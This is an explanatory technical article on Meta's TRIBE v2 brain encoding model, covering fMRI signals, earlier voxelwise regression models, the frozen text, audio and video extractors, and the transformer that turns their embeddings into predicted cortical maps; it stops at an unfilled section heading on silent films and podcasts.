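# TRIBE v2: how Meta's model predicts brain responses from video, audio and text embeddings

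## What does TRIBE v2 do, and what came before it?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial neural network that predicts how the human brain responds to a film, a sound recording or a text. FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta, released it on 26 March 2026. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder". The three modalities are video, audio and text, and the network accepts any one of them or all three together.

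Given a one-minute film clip with dialogue, TRIBE v2 returns 60 maps of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, one for each second. Each map holds 20,484 numbers, one for every point on a standard mesh of the cortical surface, so a minute of film yields about 1.2 million numbers. A high value near the back of the head means that the model predicts an unusually strong signal from the visual areas there at that second. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) compares the prediction for a film clip with the average measured response of 176 people who had watched it in a scanner for the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The prediction was "zero-shot", meaning that the model had trained on other people's scans and received only the clip.

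All these numbers are predictions of what a scanner would record, so their meaning depends on what the scanner measures.

### What an fMRI scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, an indirect sign of neural activity. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has released its oxygen, which weakens the signal from the surrounding tissue. Active neurons use more oxygen, so the signal dips briefly, but blood flow then rises by more than oxygen use does. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. The fresh blood flushes out the oxygen-poor haemoglobin and the signal climbs, typically by 0.6–0.8% of its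 baseline. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, or fMRI response.

The delay comes from the blood vessels. Blood flow takes about two seconds to surge, and the signal peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity, then takes 12–20 seconds to return to baseline. If a film cuts from a face to a landscape, the cut's effect on the scan is strongest about five seconds later, mixed with the effects of what came just before and after. d'Ascoli and colleagues account for the delay with a fixed five-second shift, so to predict seconds 0 to 100 of a scan, the model receives seconds −5 to 95 of the film. The true delay varies between people and brain regions, as Koc and colleagues point out, and the rest of the network presumably has to compensate for the difference.

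Two further properties of the fMRI signal limit what we can learn from any model of it. Changes of under 1% are hard to separate from noise caused by head movement, breathing and the heartbeat. The signal also tracks the energy neurons use to receive and process input more closely than it tracks their firing. Even a perfect prediction of an fMRI scan would not show which neurons fired, or when.

Scanners record this signal in voxels, small cubes of brain that are usually a few millimetres wide and contain a few million neurons each. Brains differ in shape, so one person's voxels do not line up with another's. To compare people, researchers project the voxels onto a common mesh of the cortical surface, whose points they call vertices; the 20,484 numbers in each TRIBE v2 map belong to the vertices of a mesh named fsaverage5. A parcel is coarser: a patch of cortex whose signal researchers average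 into one number. Averaging cancels some of the noise, and it also erases any pattern smaller than the patch. The mesh covers only the cortex, so for deeper structures d'Ascoli and colleagues predict 8,802 voxels in eight regions, among them the hippocampus and the amygdala. (One of the eight, the lateral ventricles, holds fluid rather than neurons.)

TRIBE v2's predictions have no absolute scale because, before training, the researchers rescaled the signal at each vertex to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each scanning session. A prediction of +1 means one standard deviation above that vertex's average, so a vertex at +1 does not necessarily use more energy than a neighbour at +0.5.

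### Encoding models and their score

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, which means it predicts brain activity from a stimulus. A decoding model does the reverse and reconstructs words or images from a brain scan. The two are easy to confuse in news about "AI and the brain", but TRIBE v2 takes no scan as input when it makes a prediction, so it cannot decode what a particular person is seeing or thinking.

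Raw pixels and sound waves are a poor starting point for predicting brain responses, because two pictures of a dog may have almost no pixel values in common. Researchers therefore describe the stimulus by features, which can be labels that people assign by hand or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input at one layer of a neural network. A network trained on millions of videos tends to give similar embeddings to similar scenes, so a model can relate embeddings to brain responses far more easily than pixels.

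The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted signal $p_t$ and the measured signal $m_t$ at one place in the brain, over all time points $t$ of a recording that played no part in training:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)(m_t-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (m_t-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over time. A score of 1 means the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The score doesn't depend on the size of the swings, so a prediction with the right timing and half the right amplitude still scores 1. For TRIBE v2, the researchers average $r$ over places in the brain and people, and call the result the encoding score.

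No model can reach a correlation of 1 on real scans, because two recordings of the same person watching the same film differ, while an encoding model gives the same prediction both times. The part of the signal that repeats sets an upper limit on the correlation, called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.3 may be poor in a region with a high ceiling but close to the maximum possible in a noisy one.

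### One regression per voxel

For roughly two decades researchers have built encoding models mostly by linear regression. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, give a tutorial on the method. One person watches or listens to something in the scanner. The researchers extract features $x_k$ from the stimulus, and for each voxel $v$ they fit a weighted sum of those features at several delays $d$:

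$$\hat y_v(t)=\sum_d\sum_k w_{v,k,d}\;x_k(t-d)$$

If scans are two seconds apart and the delays range from 0 to 8 seconds, the prediction for second 30 uses the features at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. The weights across the delays show how quickly each voxel's blood supply responds, so the method doesn't need a fixed five-second shift.

An embedding of 1,280 numbers at five delays needs 6,400 weights per voxel. A typical 3-tesla scan has about 100,000 voxels, so one person's model needs about 640 million weights. With this many weights, minimising the squared error alone would fit noise in the data. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\sum_{k,d} w_{v,k,d}^2$, to the squared error. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing candidate values on held-out data.

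The method is attractive because people can interpret its results. Each set of features amounts to a hypothesis about what a part of the brain represents, and the scores show where that hypothesis holds. In the tutorial's dataset, five people watched short silent clips. Dupré la Tour and colleagues fit two sets of features together, one of hand-written labels for the objects and actions on screen and one of measurements of motion in each part of the picture. The labels predicted activity in visual areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces or bodies, and the motion measurements predicted activity in early visual areas and motion-sensitive ones.

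### The three limits that Meta's researchers saw

d'Ascoli and colleagues object to three things in this tradition: it is linear, it is specific to one person or task, and it usually handles one modality at a time.

Linearity matters most where different kinds of input interact. For example, a voxel might respond to a voice only if the speaker's face is on screen. A weighted sum of audio and video features can add one contribution for the voice and another for the face, but it can't make one depend on the other. Because the embeddings come from highly nonlinear networks, a linear readout can still capture complicated properties of the picture or the sound. But it misses effects that depend on the combination of the two, unless a feature already encodes that combination.

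*When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Xu, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear predictors on three datasets of 154, 10 and 4 people. Nonlinear predictors can beat linear readouts when the stimulus is the only input, as it is for TRIBE v2. When the predictor also receives the recent measured signal from the same brain, a linear model that extrapolates from that signal is hard to beat. These results support the objection to linearity, but less strongly than the claim that brains and networks are not linearly related might suggest.

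The complaint about specificity is that a separate model for each person has to start from scratch and cannot learn what brains have in common. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Irani, 2024) addressed this before TRIBE with an encoder for still images that trains on many people, datasets and scanners at once. The encoder learns a short list of numbers for each voxel, which determines the image features used to predict that voxel's response. d'Ascoli and colleagues call this the closest approach to their own, but note that it covers only vision.

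Dupré la Tour and colleagues defend fitting a separate model to each person. They argue that brains differ, that projecting them onto a shared template and averaging blurs those differences, and that each additional participant is a complete replication of the experiment. The disagreement is partly about goals. Separate fitting makes sense for mapping one brain in detail, but predicting the response of a person who has no scan requires pooling data from other people.

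A few groups had already built encoders on networks that process pictures and language together. These encoders kept the linear readout, and the networks mostly handled still images and text, without sound or motion. The encoders also inherited the way each network had learned to combine pictures and text for its original task, which may differ from how the brain combines them. Meta's researchers wanted their model to learn from brain data how to combine modalities.

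### TRIBE v1

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) published their first attempt, *TRIBE*, that July. They trained one network on brain scans of four people watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films, including *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The data came from Courtois NeuroMod, a Canadian project that scans a few volunteers for a very long time.

Version 1 already had the basic design of version 2. Three pretrained AI models, one each for video, audio and text, turn the film into embeddings. These models stay frozen, meaning that training on brain data does not change them. A transformer with eight layers, the architecture behind modern language models, then processes the combined embeddings, letting every time step draw on information from the others. A final linear layer, with separate weights for each of the four people, converts the result into 1,000 numbers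 for every scan (every 1.49 seconds), one per cortical parcel.

The researchers won the Algonauts 2025 competition for predicting brain responses to films with an ensemble of 1,000 such networks. Each network was trained from a different random start, and the settings varied between them. *TRIBE* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

They also tested which parts of the design mattered. The full model, trained on four people together, had an encoding score of 0.31. Training a separate model for each person lowered the score to 0.29, and removing the transformer lowered it to 0.23. The larger drop does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the transformer also passes information between time steps, and removing it takes away both.

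To find the noise ceiling, d'Ascoli and colleagues used two films that each person had watched twice. If the two recordings of a parcel correlate at $\rho_{\text{self}}$, their formula for the best possible score is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/\rho_{\text{self}}}}$$

which gives 0.58 for a parcel whose two recordings correlate at 0.2. Divided by this ceiling, the model's score averaged 0.54. The 2025 paper equates that with 54% of the explainable variance, which is too generous: the share of variance is the square of a correlation, so the figure is nearer 30%.

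The researchers acknowledged that version 1 divided the brain into coarse parcels and used data from only four people. They also noted that it covered perception and comprehension but not memory, decisions or behaviour.

### What changed in version 2

Version 2 mainly changes what the network predicts and whose scans it learns from, to address the first version's reliance on parcels and a small number of people. It uses the same three frozen models as extractors, and its transformer still has eight layers.

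| | TRIBE v1 | TRIBE v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted places | 1,000 cortical parcels | 20,484 cortical vertices and 8,802 deeper voxels |
| Time between predictions | 1.49 seconds | 1 second |
| People in training | 4 | 25 |
| Training material | One series and four films | Films and series, spoken stories, short clips with sound, silent video |
| Combined embedding per time step | 3 × 1,024 numbers | 3 × 384 numbers |
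| Prediction for people outside training | Not tested | Tested on four further datasets |
| Controlled laboratory stimuli | Not tested | Tested |
| Slow drifts in the scanner signal | Left in | Removed |

Meta advertises the finer grid most, as part of a 70-fold gain in resolution over similar models. The ability to make predictions for new people probably matters more to users. Version 1 had a final layer for each of its four participants and none for anyone else. Version 2 adds an unseen-subject layer, which trains without labels for whose scan it is predicting and therefore learns a typical response. This layer produces the 60 maps for the one-minute clip. The maps approximate the group response, which is the average over many people, so any one person's response may differ from them.

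The last row of the table affects how to interpret the scores. Scanner signals drift slowly over a session for reasons unrelated to the film. The transformer processes a long stretch of time at once, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that it could use this drift to raise its score in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Removing the drift lowers the scores markedly but makes them a better measure of how well the model predicts responses to the film. A lower score for version 2 than for version 1 would therefore not show that the model had become worse.

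### The release

The TRIBE v2 paper has eight authors, from Stéphane d'Ascoli and Jérémy Rapin, who are named first, to Jean-Rémi King, who is named last. All eight work at FAIR, and one of them, Joséphine Raugel, also works at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Five of them wrote the paper on version 1. The current text of the version 2 paper dates from 7 May 2026.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced the paper together with the code, the trained weights and a demonstration website. Meta's *TRIBE v2*, the instructions that accompany the weights, shows how to turn a video file into a table of predictions with a few lines of Python. The software also accepts audio and text files. It converts text to speech and then transcribes the speech, because the model needs the timing of each word.

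The code and weights have a Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and share them with attribution, but only for non-commercial purposes, so an advertising firm could not use the model to test commercials for a client. The download page first listed the more permissive CC BY 4.0, and Meta corrected it on 27 March, the day after the release. Users who want the text pathway also need Meta's permission to download Llama 3.2, the language model used as the text extractor, which has its own licence.

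## How are video, sound and words turned into embeddings?

TRIBE v2 uses three pretrained networks to make its embeddings. Llama 3.2 processes words, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 processes sound and V-JEPA 2 processes video. The rest of the model receives only these embeddings, so anything about a film that they leave out cannot affect the predicted brain responses.

The inputs arrive at different rates. A film usually has 24 or more frames a second, Wav2Vec-BERT produces 50 embeddings a second, and words come at irregular intervals. d'Ascoli and colleagues put all three on a common time grid with two steps per second (2 Hz), so every half-second has one embedding for the words, one for the sound and one for the picture. This grid is twice as fine as the model's output, which is one brain map per second, and the blood response is slower than either.

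The paper outlines these steps. The configuration file of the training run, which Meta included in its first upload of the trained weights (titled *Initial commit*), gives many more details and differs from the paper in a few places.

### Words

Llama-3.2-3B is a language model with about three billion weights. Meta pretrained it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Good predictions depend on grammar, the topic and what has already happened in the text, so the model's embeddings carry information about all of these.

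For each word of the transcript, the researchers give Llama the word and up to 1,024 words before it. A long word may consist of several tokens, so they average the embeddings of its tokens at each layer. The embedding depends on the preceding words, so "bank" gets a different embedding in a conversation about a robbery than in one about fishing. Later words have no effect, because information in Llama flows only forwards through the text.

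At 150 words a minute, 1,024 words is nearly seven minutes of continuous speech, and longer in a film with long silences. No other part of the model covers as much time. V-JEPA 2 receives four seconds of video at a time, Wav2Vec-BERT receives at most 60 seconds of sound, and the transformer that later combines the embeddings works on 100 seconds. If a joke depends on a remark from five minutes earlier, only the text embeddings can reflect the connection.

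Sources disagree on whether this limit is counted in words or tokens. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide to running TRIBE v2 inside another group's toolbox, gives it as 1,024 tokens, which would be roughly a quarter less text than 1,024 words. The configuration file gives the number without a unit. Llama can take far longer inputs. If an input exceeded Llama's maximum, the software would drop the oldest words first, according to Meta's *neuralset.extractors.text.HuggingFaceText*, the documentation of the text step.

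The next step places the words on the time grid. For each half-second, the researchers sum the embeddings of all words that overlap with it. Suppose a character says "she closed the door", with these timings:

| Word | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| she | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| closed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| the | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| door | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The first half-second gets the sum of the embeddings for "she" and "closed". The next gets the sum for "closed", "the" and "door", and the one after gets only "door". Because the embeddings are summed rather than averaged, rapid speech tends to produce larger numbers than slow speech, and a half-second of silence produces zeros. The text embeddings therefore contain some information about the pace of speech as well as its meaning.

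### Text files

Meta's software gets word timings for a text file from synthetic speech. For their simulated language experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues generated the speech with a synthesiser from the French laboratory Kyutai, then used WhisperX, a transcription program, to find when each word starts and ends. The released software uses a different synthesiser, gTTS, according to Brain Encoding Response Generator.

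When a user supplies a text file, TRIBE v2 receives synthetic speech as well as words, so it predicts the response of someone who hears the text read aloud, not someone who reads it silently. A strong signal in the auditory cortex can therefore be expected even though the user supplied no sound. A slower or differently accented voice changes both the word timings and the audio embeddings, so two users with the same text and different synthesisers should expect somewhat different brain maps. Transcribing the speech can also introduce errors. If the program gets an unusual name wrong, Llama may receive the wrong word although the user typed the right one.

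An audio file likewise supplies sound and transcribed words. Only a video file can supply all three modalities.

### Sound

Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 is a speech network trained without transcripts. Its developers hid stretches of speech recordings and trained the network to identify the missing sound from the sound around it. Embeddings useful for this task reflect which speech sounds occur and which tend to follow one another. Film soundtracks also contain music, footsteps and traffic, which a network trained on speech may represent less well.

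The software first normalises the waveform, an option described in Meta's *neuralset.extractors.audio.HuggingFaceAudio* and switched on in the released settings. This makes the network's input similar for quiet and loud recordings, but preserves changes in loudness within a recording. The chunks are 60 seconds long in the paper, while the configuration file allows 30 to 60 seconds. A 60-second chunk yields 3,000 embeddings at each layer. The researchers resample these to 120, so each half-second step represents 25 of the originals. This loses the exact timing of syllables, which fMRI could not resolve anyway.

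Unlike Llama, Wav2Vec-BERT passes information both forwards and backwards in time. The embedding for second 10 of a chunk can therefore reflect a scream at second 12, which a viewer has not yet heard. The amount of later sound that an embedding can reflect falls from up to a minute at the start of the chunk to none at the end.

d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the audio embeddings contain information about the future and the other two kinds do not. This is less worrying than it may seem. The scan is not part of the input, so the extra information doesn't leak the answer to the model. The combining transformer also passes information in both directions across its 100 seconds, so a network that used only past sound would not make the whole model depend only on the past. But it does limit some uses. As trained, TRIBE v2 suits finished recordings, and anyone who wanted second-by-second predictions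 from a live broadcast would have to withhold information that the model had during training.

### Moving pictures

V-JEPA 2 is a video network from Meta. TRIBE v2 uses the Giant version, which has about a billion weights. In pretraining, the network received videos with parts blanked out and learned to predict the embeddings of the missing parts from the rest. It did not have to reproduce the missing pixels, which favours embeddings that capture objects and movement over unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

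For each half-second step, the software gives the network 64 frames from the four seconds up to that point. Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.video* spaces them evenly, one every sixteenth of a second. Successive windows overlap by three and a half seconds, so a cut in the film shows up in the embeddings gradually. Half a second after a cut from a kitchen to a beach, about eight of the 64 frames show the beach, and it takes four seconds for all of them to show it.

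At the start of a file there are no earlier frames, so the software repeats the first one. In the first window, 56 of the 64 frames are identical. The configuration file also cuts long videos into pieces of 30 to 60 seconds, and the same padding may recur at the start of every piece. In very short clips, the padding affects most of the input. In a three-second clip, for example, every window contains some repeated frames.

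The configuration file also has settings for DINOv2, a network for still images. The list of active features contains only text, audio and video, so TRIBE v2 doesn't use DINOv2.

### What patch averaging saves and loses

V-JEPA 2 takes a window of 64 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, and divides it into blocks called patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. This gives 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 patches per window, and each patch has its own embedding of 1,408 numbers at every layer.

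d'Ascoli and colleagues average over all the patches, which leaves one embedding per layer. They call this necessary to keep the data to a manageable size, and the arithmetic supports them. The software stores 20 layers for each half-second, at four bytes per number. An hour of film takes about 0.8 gigabytes with averaging and would take about 6.6 terabytes without it.

Averaging the patch embeddings loses much of the information about position. For example, two clips of the same face against a plain wall, one with the face on the left and one with it on the right, contain the same kinds of patches in different places, so their averages are nearly the same. Some trace of position may survive, because each patch's embedding already depends on its own location and on the other patches, but the average mixes these traces together. The average also covers all four seconds, so it preserves the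 order of events only where the embeddings of individual patches already encode it.

The loss matters most in the early visual areas at the back of the brain. Neighbouring points of cortex there respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so a vertex may respond to a face on the left but barely respond to the same face on the right. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect patch averaging to lower the accuracy in these areas. For the same reason, the model should fail to reproduce the brain's map of the visual field. Areas that respond to faces or places wherever they appear should be less affected.

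Some reduction was unavoidable, but a milder one would have been practical. Averaging within each quarter of the picture would produce four embeddings instead of one and take about 3.2 gigabytes per hour of film. It would also keep the left side separate from the right and the top from the bottom. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so we don't know how much accuracy this would recover.

### Why the extractors stay frozen

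The researchers left the three networks unchanged instead of training them further on brain scans, which could have made their embeddings better suited to predicting fMRI responses. One obvious reason is that this saved computation. Computing the embeddings took 24 hours on 128 V100 graphics processors, but because the networks didn't change, the researchers could do this once, save the embeddings to disk and reuse them throughout training. Training the rest of the model then took 24 hours on a single V100.

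If the three networks weren't frozen, they would have to run again on every pass through the training data. The researchers trained for up to 15 passes, which would take about 46,000 processor-hours for extraction alone. Adjusting billions of weights would add to that.

d'Ascoli and colleagues give a different reason in the paper, which is that frozen networks make the model robust to unfamiliar material. Their evidence is the first version's win in the Algonauts competition. The idea is plausible. The networks learned from far more varied material than the films and stories in the brain datasets, and further training on scans from 25 people could erase some of what they learned while fitting noise in the scans. But the competition result shows only that a model with frozen extractors can do well. To show that freezing helps, the researchers would need to compare it with a version in which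 they also train the extractors.

TRIBE v2 keeps its pretrained networks frozen, so training changes only how it uses their embeddings. The drawback is that if V-JEPA 2 discards something the visual cortex responds to, training on more brain data can't recover it. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite work that instead fine-tunes a pretrained speech network on brain responses to language.

Saved embeddings help only with material the networks have already processed, so a user has to run the extractors on any new film. Brain Encoding Response Generator recommends a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and warns that an ordinary processor is very slow.

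### From many layers to 1,152 numbers

Each extractor has dozens of layers, and each layer produces its own embedding of the input. Early layers generally represent features closer to the raw input, such as edges or pitch, while later ones tend to represent objects, words or meaning. Different brain areas may match different layers, which is a reason to keep several, but keeping all of them would make the input to TRIBE v2 very large.

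In the paper, the researchers divide each network's layers into groups and average the embeddings within each group, which they say retains both low-level and high-level information. The released settings seem to retain much less of the low-level information.

The software selects 20 evenly spaced layers from each network, numbered 0 to 19 here. The configuration file lists the depths 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. In Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.base*, these depths mark the boundaries of two groups of layers. The code averages layers 9 to 13 into one embedding and layers 14 to 19 into another. It leaves out layers 0 to 8, which cover nearly half of each network.

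This reading depends on the public version of the library, which may differ from the version Meta used for training, but two other details support it. The configuration file stores the training run in a folder named "half_depth", and the released weights fit exactly two groups per modality. The group count also appears in *TRIBE v2 — Rust Edition*, the documentation of an independent port that converts Meta's weights for use in the programming language Rust.

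Dropping the early layers and averaging the patches make the released model poorly suited to studying how the brain processes edges or their positions, though some low-level information still reaches the later layers.

The next step joins the two group averages end to end and reduces them to 384 numbers. For modality $m$ at time step $t$, let $g_{m,1}(t)$ and $g_{m,2}(t)$ be the two averages. The model computes

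$$z_m(t)=W_m\begin{bmatrix}g_{m,1}(t)\\ g_{m,2}(t)\end{bmatrix}+b_m$$

where $W_m$ is a matrix with 384 rows and $b_m$ is a list of 384 constants. Each of the 384 results is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the two averages. Text, audio and video each have their own matrix, and the three matrices together contain about 4.2 million weights. This is the first step that the model learns from brain scans. Training can therefore favour the combinations of features that help to predict fMRI responses, even though it can't change the features themselves.

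According to the paper, the next step is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the 384 numbers and divides by their standard deviation so that all three modalities have a similar scale. The released model may skip this step. The port's source code, *tribev2 0.0.4*, applies normalisation only if the projection has additional hidden layers, and Meta's released settings specify no such layers. According to the port's documentation, every layer matches Meta's original numerically, which suggests that the original has no normalisation at this point either.

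Normalisation matters for words because the embeddings of all the words in a half-second are added together. A half-second with three words can therefore have a larger embedding than a half-second with one, and this difference in size reaches the next stage because there is no normalisation to largely remove it.

Finally, the model places the three sets of 384 numbers side by side:

$$x(t)=\big[\,z_{\text{text}}(t),\;z_{\text{audio}}(t),\;z_{\text{video}}(t)\,\big]$$

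The result is a list of 1,152 numbers. Each modality still has its own third of the list because the modalities have not been mixed yet. If a modality is absent, as video is for a podcast, the port fills its third with zeros. The model can work with such gaps because modalities were randomly blanked during training, a technique called modality dropout.

### A 100-second clip in the released model

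A 100-second clip gives 200 time steps. If its characters speak 150 words a minute, Llama processes 250 words, each with its preceding context. Wav2Vec-BERT produces 5,000 embeddings per layer, which the software resamples to 200. V-JEPA 2 processes 200 windows of 64 frames, or 12,800 frames, although a clip at 24 frames a second contains only 2,400. Because the windows overlap, the network processes the same stretch of film about eight times, which helps explain why extraction takes so much computation.

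The table follows the numbers for a single half-second, with the widths from the port's documentation.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractor | Llama-3.2-3B | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | V-JEPA 2 Giant |
| Material available to the network | The word and up to 1,024 before it | A chunk of up to 60 seconds | The last 4 seconds |
| Reduction to one embedding per layer | Average over tokens, sum over words | Resampling from 50 Hz to 2 Hz | Average over 8,192 patches |
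| Two layer groups | 2 × 3,072 | 2 × 1,024 | 2 × 1,408 |
| Joined end to end | 6,144 | 2,048 | 2,816 |
| After the projection | 384 | 384 | 384 |

The three joined lists contain 11,008 numbers in total, and the projections reduce them to 1,152. The projections reduce each modality to 384 numbers regardless of its extractor's width, so text shrinks 16-fold and audio only about 5-fold. For the whole clip, the transformer's input is a table of 200 rows and 1,152 columns, or 230,400 numbers.

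The paper gives a width of 2,048 for text instead of the port's 3,072, and 1,280 for video instead of 1,408. The port's figures must be correct for the released model, because a projection that takes 6,144 numbers cannot accept two groups of 2,048. They are also the standard widths of Llama-3.2-3B and V-JEPA 2 Giant. The paper's figures match the next smaller model in each family, Llama-3.2-1B and V-JEPA 2 Huge, so they may be left over from earlier experiments. The discrepancy doesn't affect the later stages, where each modality has 384 numbers either way, but it would mislead anyone who rebuilt the model from the paper alone.

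The short example in the port's documentation gets the timing wrong. It passes 100 time steps to the model and gets 100 predictions back. At 2 Hz, those steps cover 50 seconds of film, while the predictions are meant to cover 100 seconds. The code runs without an error, but with real embeddings the predicted responses would unfold at half speed.

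## How are the three sets of embeddings combined into a predicted brain map?

For each 100-second window, the trainable part of TRIBE v2 receives 200 lists of 1,152 numbers, one list per half-second, and returns 100 brain maps of 20,484 numbers each. A transformer combines information across modalities and moments, and a linear layer then turns each resulting list into a brain map.

The paper leaves out some of the sizes in this part of the model. The configuration file in *Initial commit* gives most of them, and the independent Rust port shows the order of the steps. According to *tribev2-rs*, the port's main page, its predictions for a test input differ from those of Meta's code by at most 0.0000013. The port is therefore good evidence of what the released model computes.

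### Attention

Attention is the step in which different moments of the film exchange information. Let $x_i$ be the list of numbers for half-second $i$. The model multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query of each half-second with the keys of all 200, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n=1}^{200}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{200}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

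The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key match. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the 200 weights add up to 1. A query in TRIBE v2 has $d = 144$ numbers, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a convenient range.

Suppose a window had only three half-seconds, containing a gunshot, a scream and a silence, and the query for the silence scored 2, 1 and 0 against their three keys. The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the result for the silence would come mostly from the gunshot.

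A voxelwise regression also combines several moments, but the weight it gives to the moment four seconds earlier stays the same throughout the film. In attention, the weights depend on the content, so a gunshot 20 seconds earlier can count for more than an empty corridor two seconds earlier.

### Eight layers with eight heads

One set of weights can express only one pattern of relevance, so each layer runs attention eight times in parallel, with separate matrices for each run. One of these eight "heads" might pick out recent speech and another the last change of scene, although the paper doesn't examine what individual heads do. The layer joins the eight outputs into 1,152 numbers, multiplies them by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the original list.

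Each list then passes separately through a small feed-forward network, which expands it to 4,608 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and reduces it back to 1,152. This lets the model make the effect of a voice depend on whether a face is on screen, which a weighted sum of audio and video features can't do. For example, one of the 4,608 numbers could start at −1.5 and increase by 1 for a voice and by 1 for a face. It would then be 0.5 if both are present and −0.5 if only one is. The nonlinear function keeps positive numbers positive and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so a clear positive output means that a voice and a face occurred together.

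The transformer has eight such layers, each working on the output of the one before. For each window, it computes a new set of 8 × 8 × 200 × 200 attention weights, or about 2.6 million.

The released model also uses a method called ScaleNorm inside the transformer to rescale each list to a common overall magnitude. ScaleNorm multiplies all 1,152 numbers in a list by the same factor, so it preserves the proportions between modalities, including the larger share that text can have when a half-second contains many words.

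### Keeping track of time

The attention formula contains no information about order. If someone shuffled the 200 half-seconds, each would get the same result as before, but in a different place. The blood response is delayed, so predicting it requires information about which events came first and by how much.

d'Ascoli and colleagues add a learned list of 1,152 numbers to the input at each position in the window. The first half-second always gets the same list, the second gets another, and so on. The released model does this too, but its configuration also switches on rotary position embeddings, which the paper doesn't mention. These rotate part of each query and key by an angle proportional to its time step. If $R_i$ is the rotation for step $i$, then

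$$(R_i\,q)\cdot(R_j\,k)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k)$$

so the rotation affects the score only through the distance $j-i$ between the two moments. In the released model it applies to 72 of the 144 numbers in each head. This suits the task, because the blood response to a gunshot takes about as long whether the shot comes at second 10 of a window or at second 70. The learned position lists are tied to a place in the window instead. Cutting the same film at different points can therefore change the predictions.

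The table of learned positions has 1,024 rows, but a 100-second window uses only the first 200. The other 824 rows probably still hold their random starting values, since no training window reached them and the configuration has no weight decay, which would have shrunk them. If a user bypassed Meta's software and passed five minutes of film to the transformer at once, the transformer would add meaningless numbers to the last two thirds of the time steps without raising an error.

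Longer films must therefore be split. The configuration cuts them into 100-second windows with no overlap, so the transformer has no access to second 99 when it predicts the start of the next window. The text embeddings still carry some earlier context, since they can cover several minutes of dialogue. But the blood response to a sound or an image can last 20 seconds, so the first few maps of each window are probably less accurate because the transformer lacks part of the film that shaped the real signal. The port lets users choose overlapping windows, and with enough overlap they could discard those first maps.

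### Drawing on later moments

Unlike Llama, the transformer is not causal, meaning that each half-second can draw on later ones as well as earlier ones.

Access to later moments of the film helps the transformer correct for the fixed five-second shift between film and scan. The shift pairs second 30 of the scan with second 25 of the film. If the signal in some region peaks after only four seconds, the relevant moment is second 26. A causal transformer could not use that moment because it comes after the paired one, even though the person in the scanner had already seen it.

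Film from after second 30 can't have affected the scan at second 30, but it may still improve the prediction. For example, a scream at second 33 suggests that the preceding scene was tense and that viewers expected something to happen.

The model's prediction for one moment can depend on what comes later in the clip, which can mislead researchers who run experiments on the model. Suppose a researcher compares two versions of a clip that are identical for 40 seconds and then end differently. The predicted brain maps may differ before the endings begin, which could not happen in viewers who didn't know the ending. A simple safeguard is to run the model on the shared part alone and check whether the prediction changes.

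### From half-seconds to seconds of scan

The input has two steps per second and the output has one map per second, so the model averages each pair of neighbouring steps. In the paper this happens straight after the transformer. In the code of *tribev2 0.0.4* it happens at the very end, after the output layer. The maps are the same either way, because averaging and a linear layer can swap places:

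$$W\,\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}+b=\frac{(Wu_1+b)+(Wu_2+b)}{2}$$

The later averaging only costs more computation, since the output layer has to process 200 steps instead of 100.

For training, d'Ascoli and colleagues also put the scans on a one-second grid by interpolating linearly between measurements, because the datasets come from scanners with different intervals between images. In the Courtois NeuroMod data, which has an image every 1.49 seconds, the value at 1 second is 33% of the value at 0 seconds plus 67% of the value at 1.49 seconds. The one-second grid gives the datasets a common format, but it doesn't mean that the model resolves brain activity to the second.

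With the five-second shift, the prediction for second 30 of a scan corresponds to the film steps at 25.0 and 25.5 seconds. The released software labels each map with the film time, so this map is labeled second 25 and already shows the predicted delayed response to an event at that second. A user who adds another five seconds would get the response predicted for ten seconds after the event.

### Silent films and podcasts

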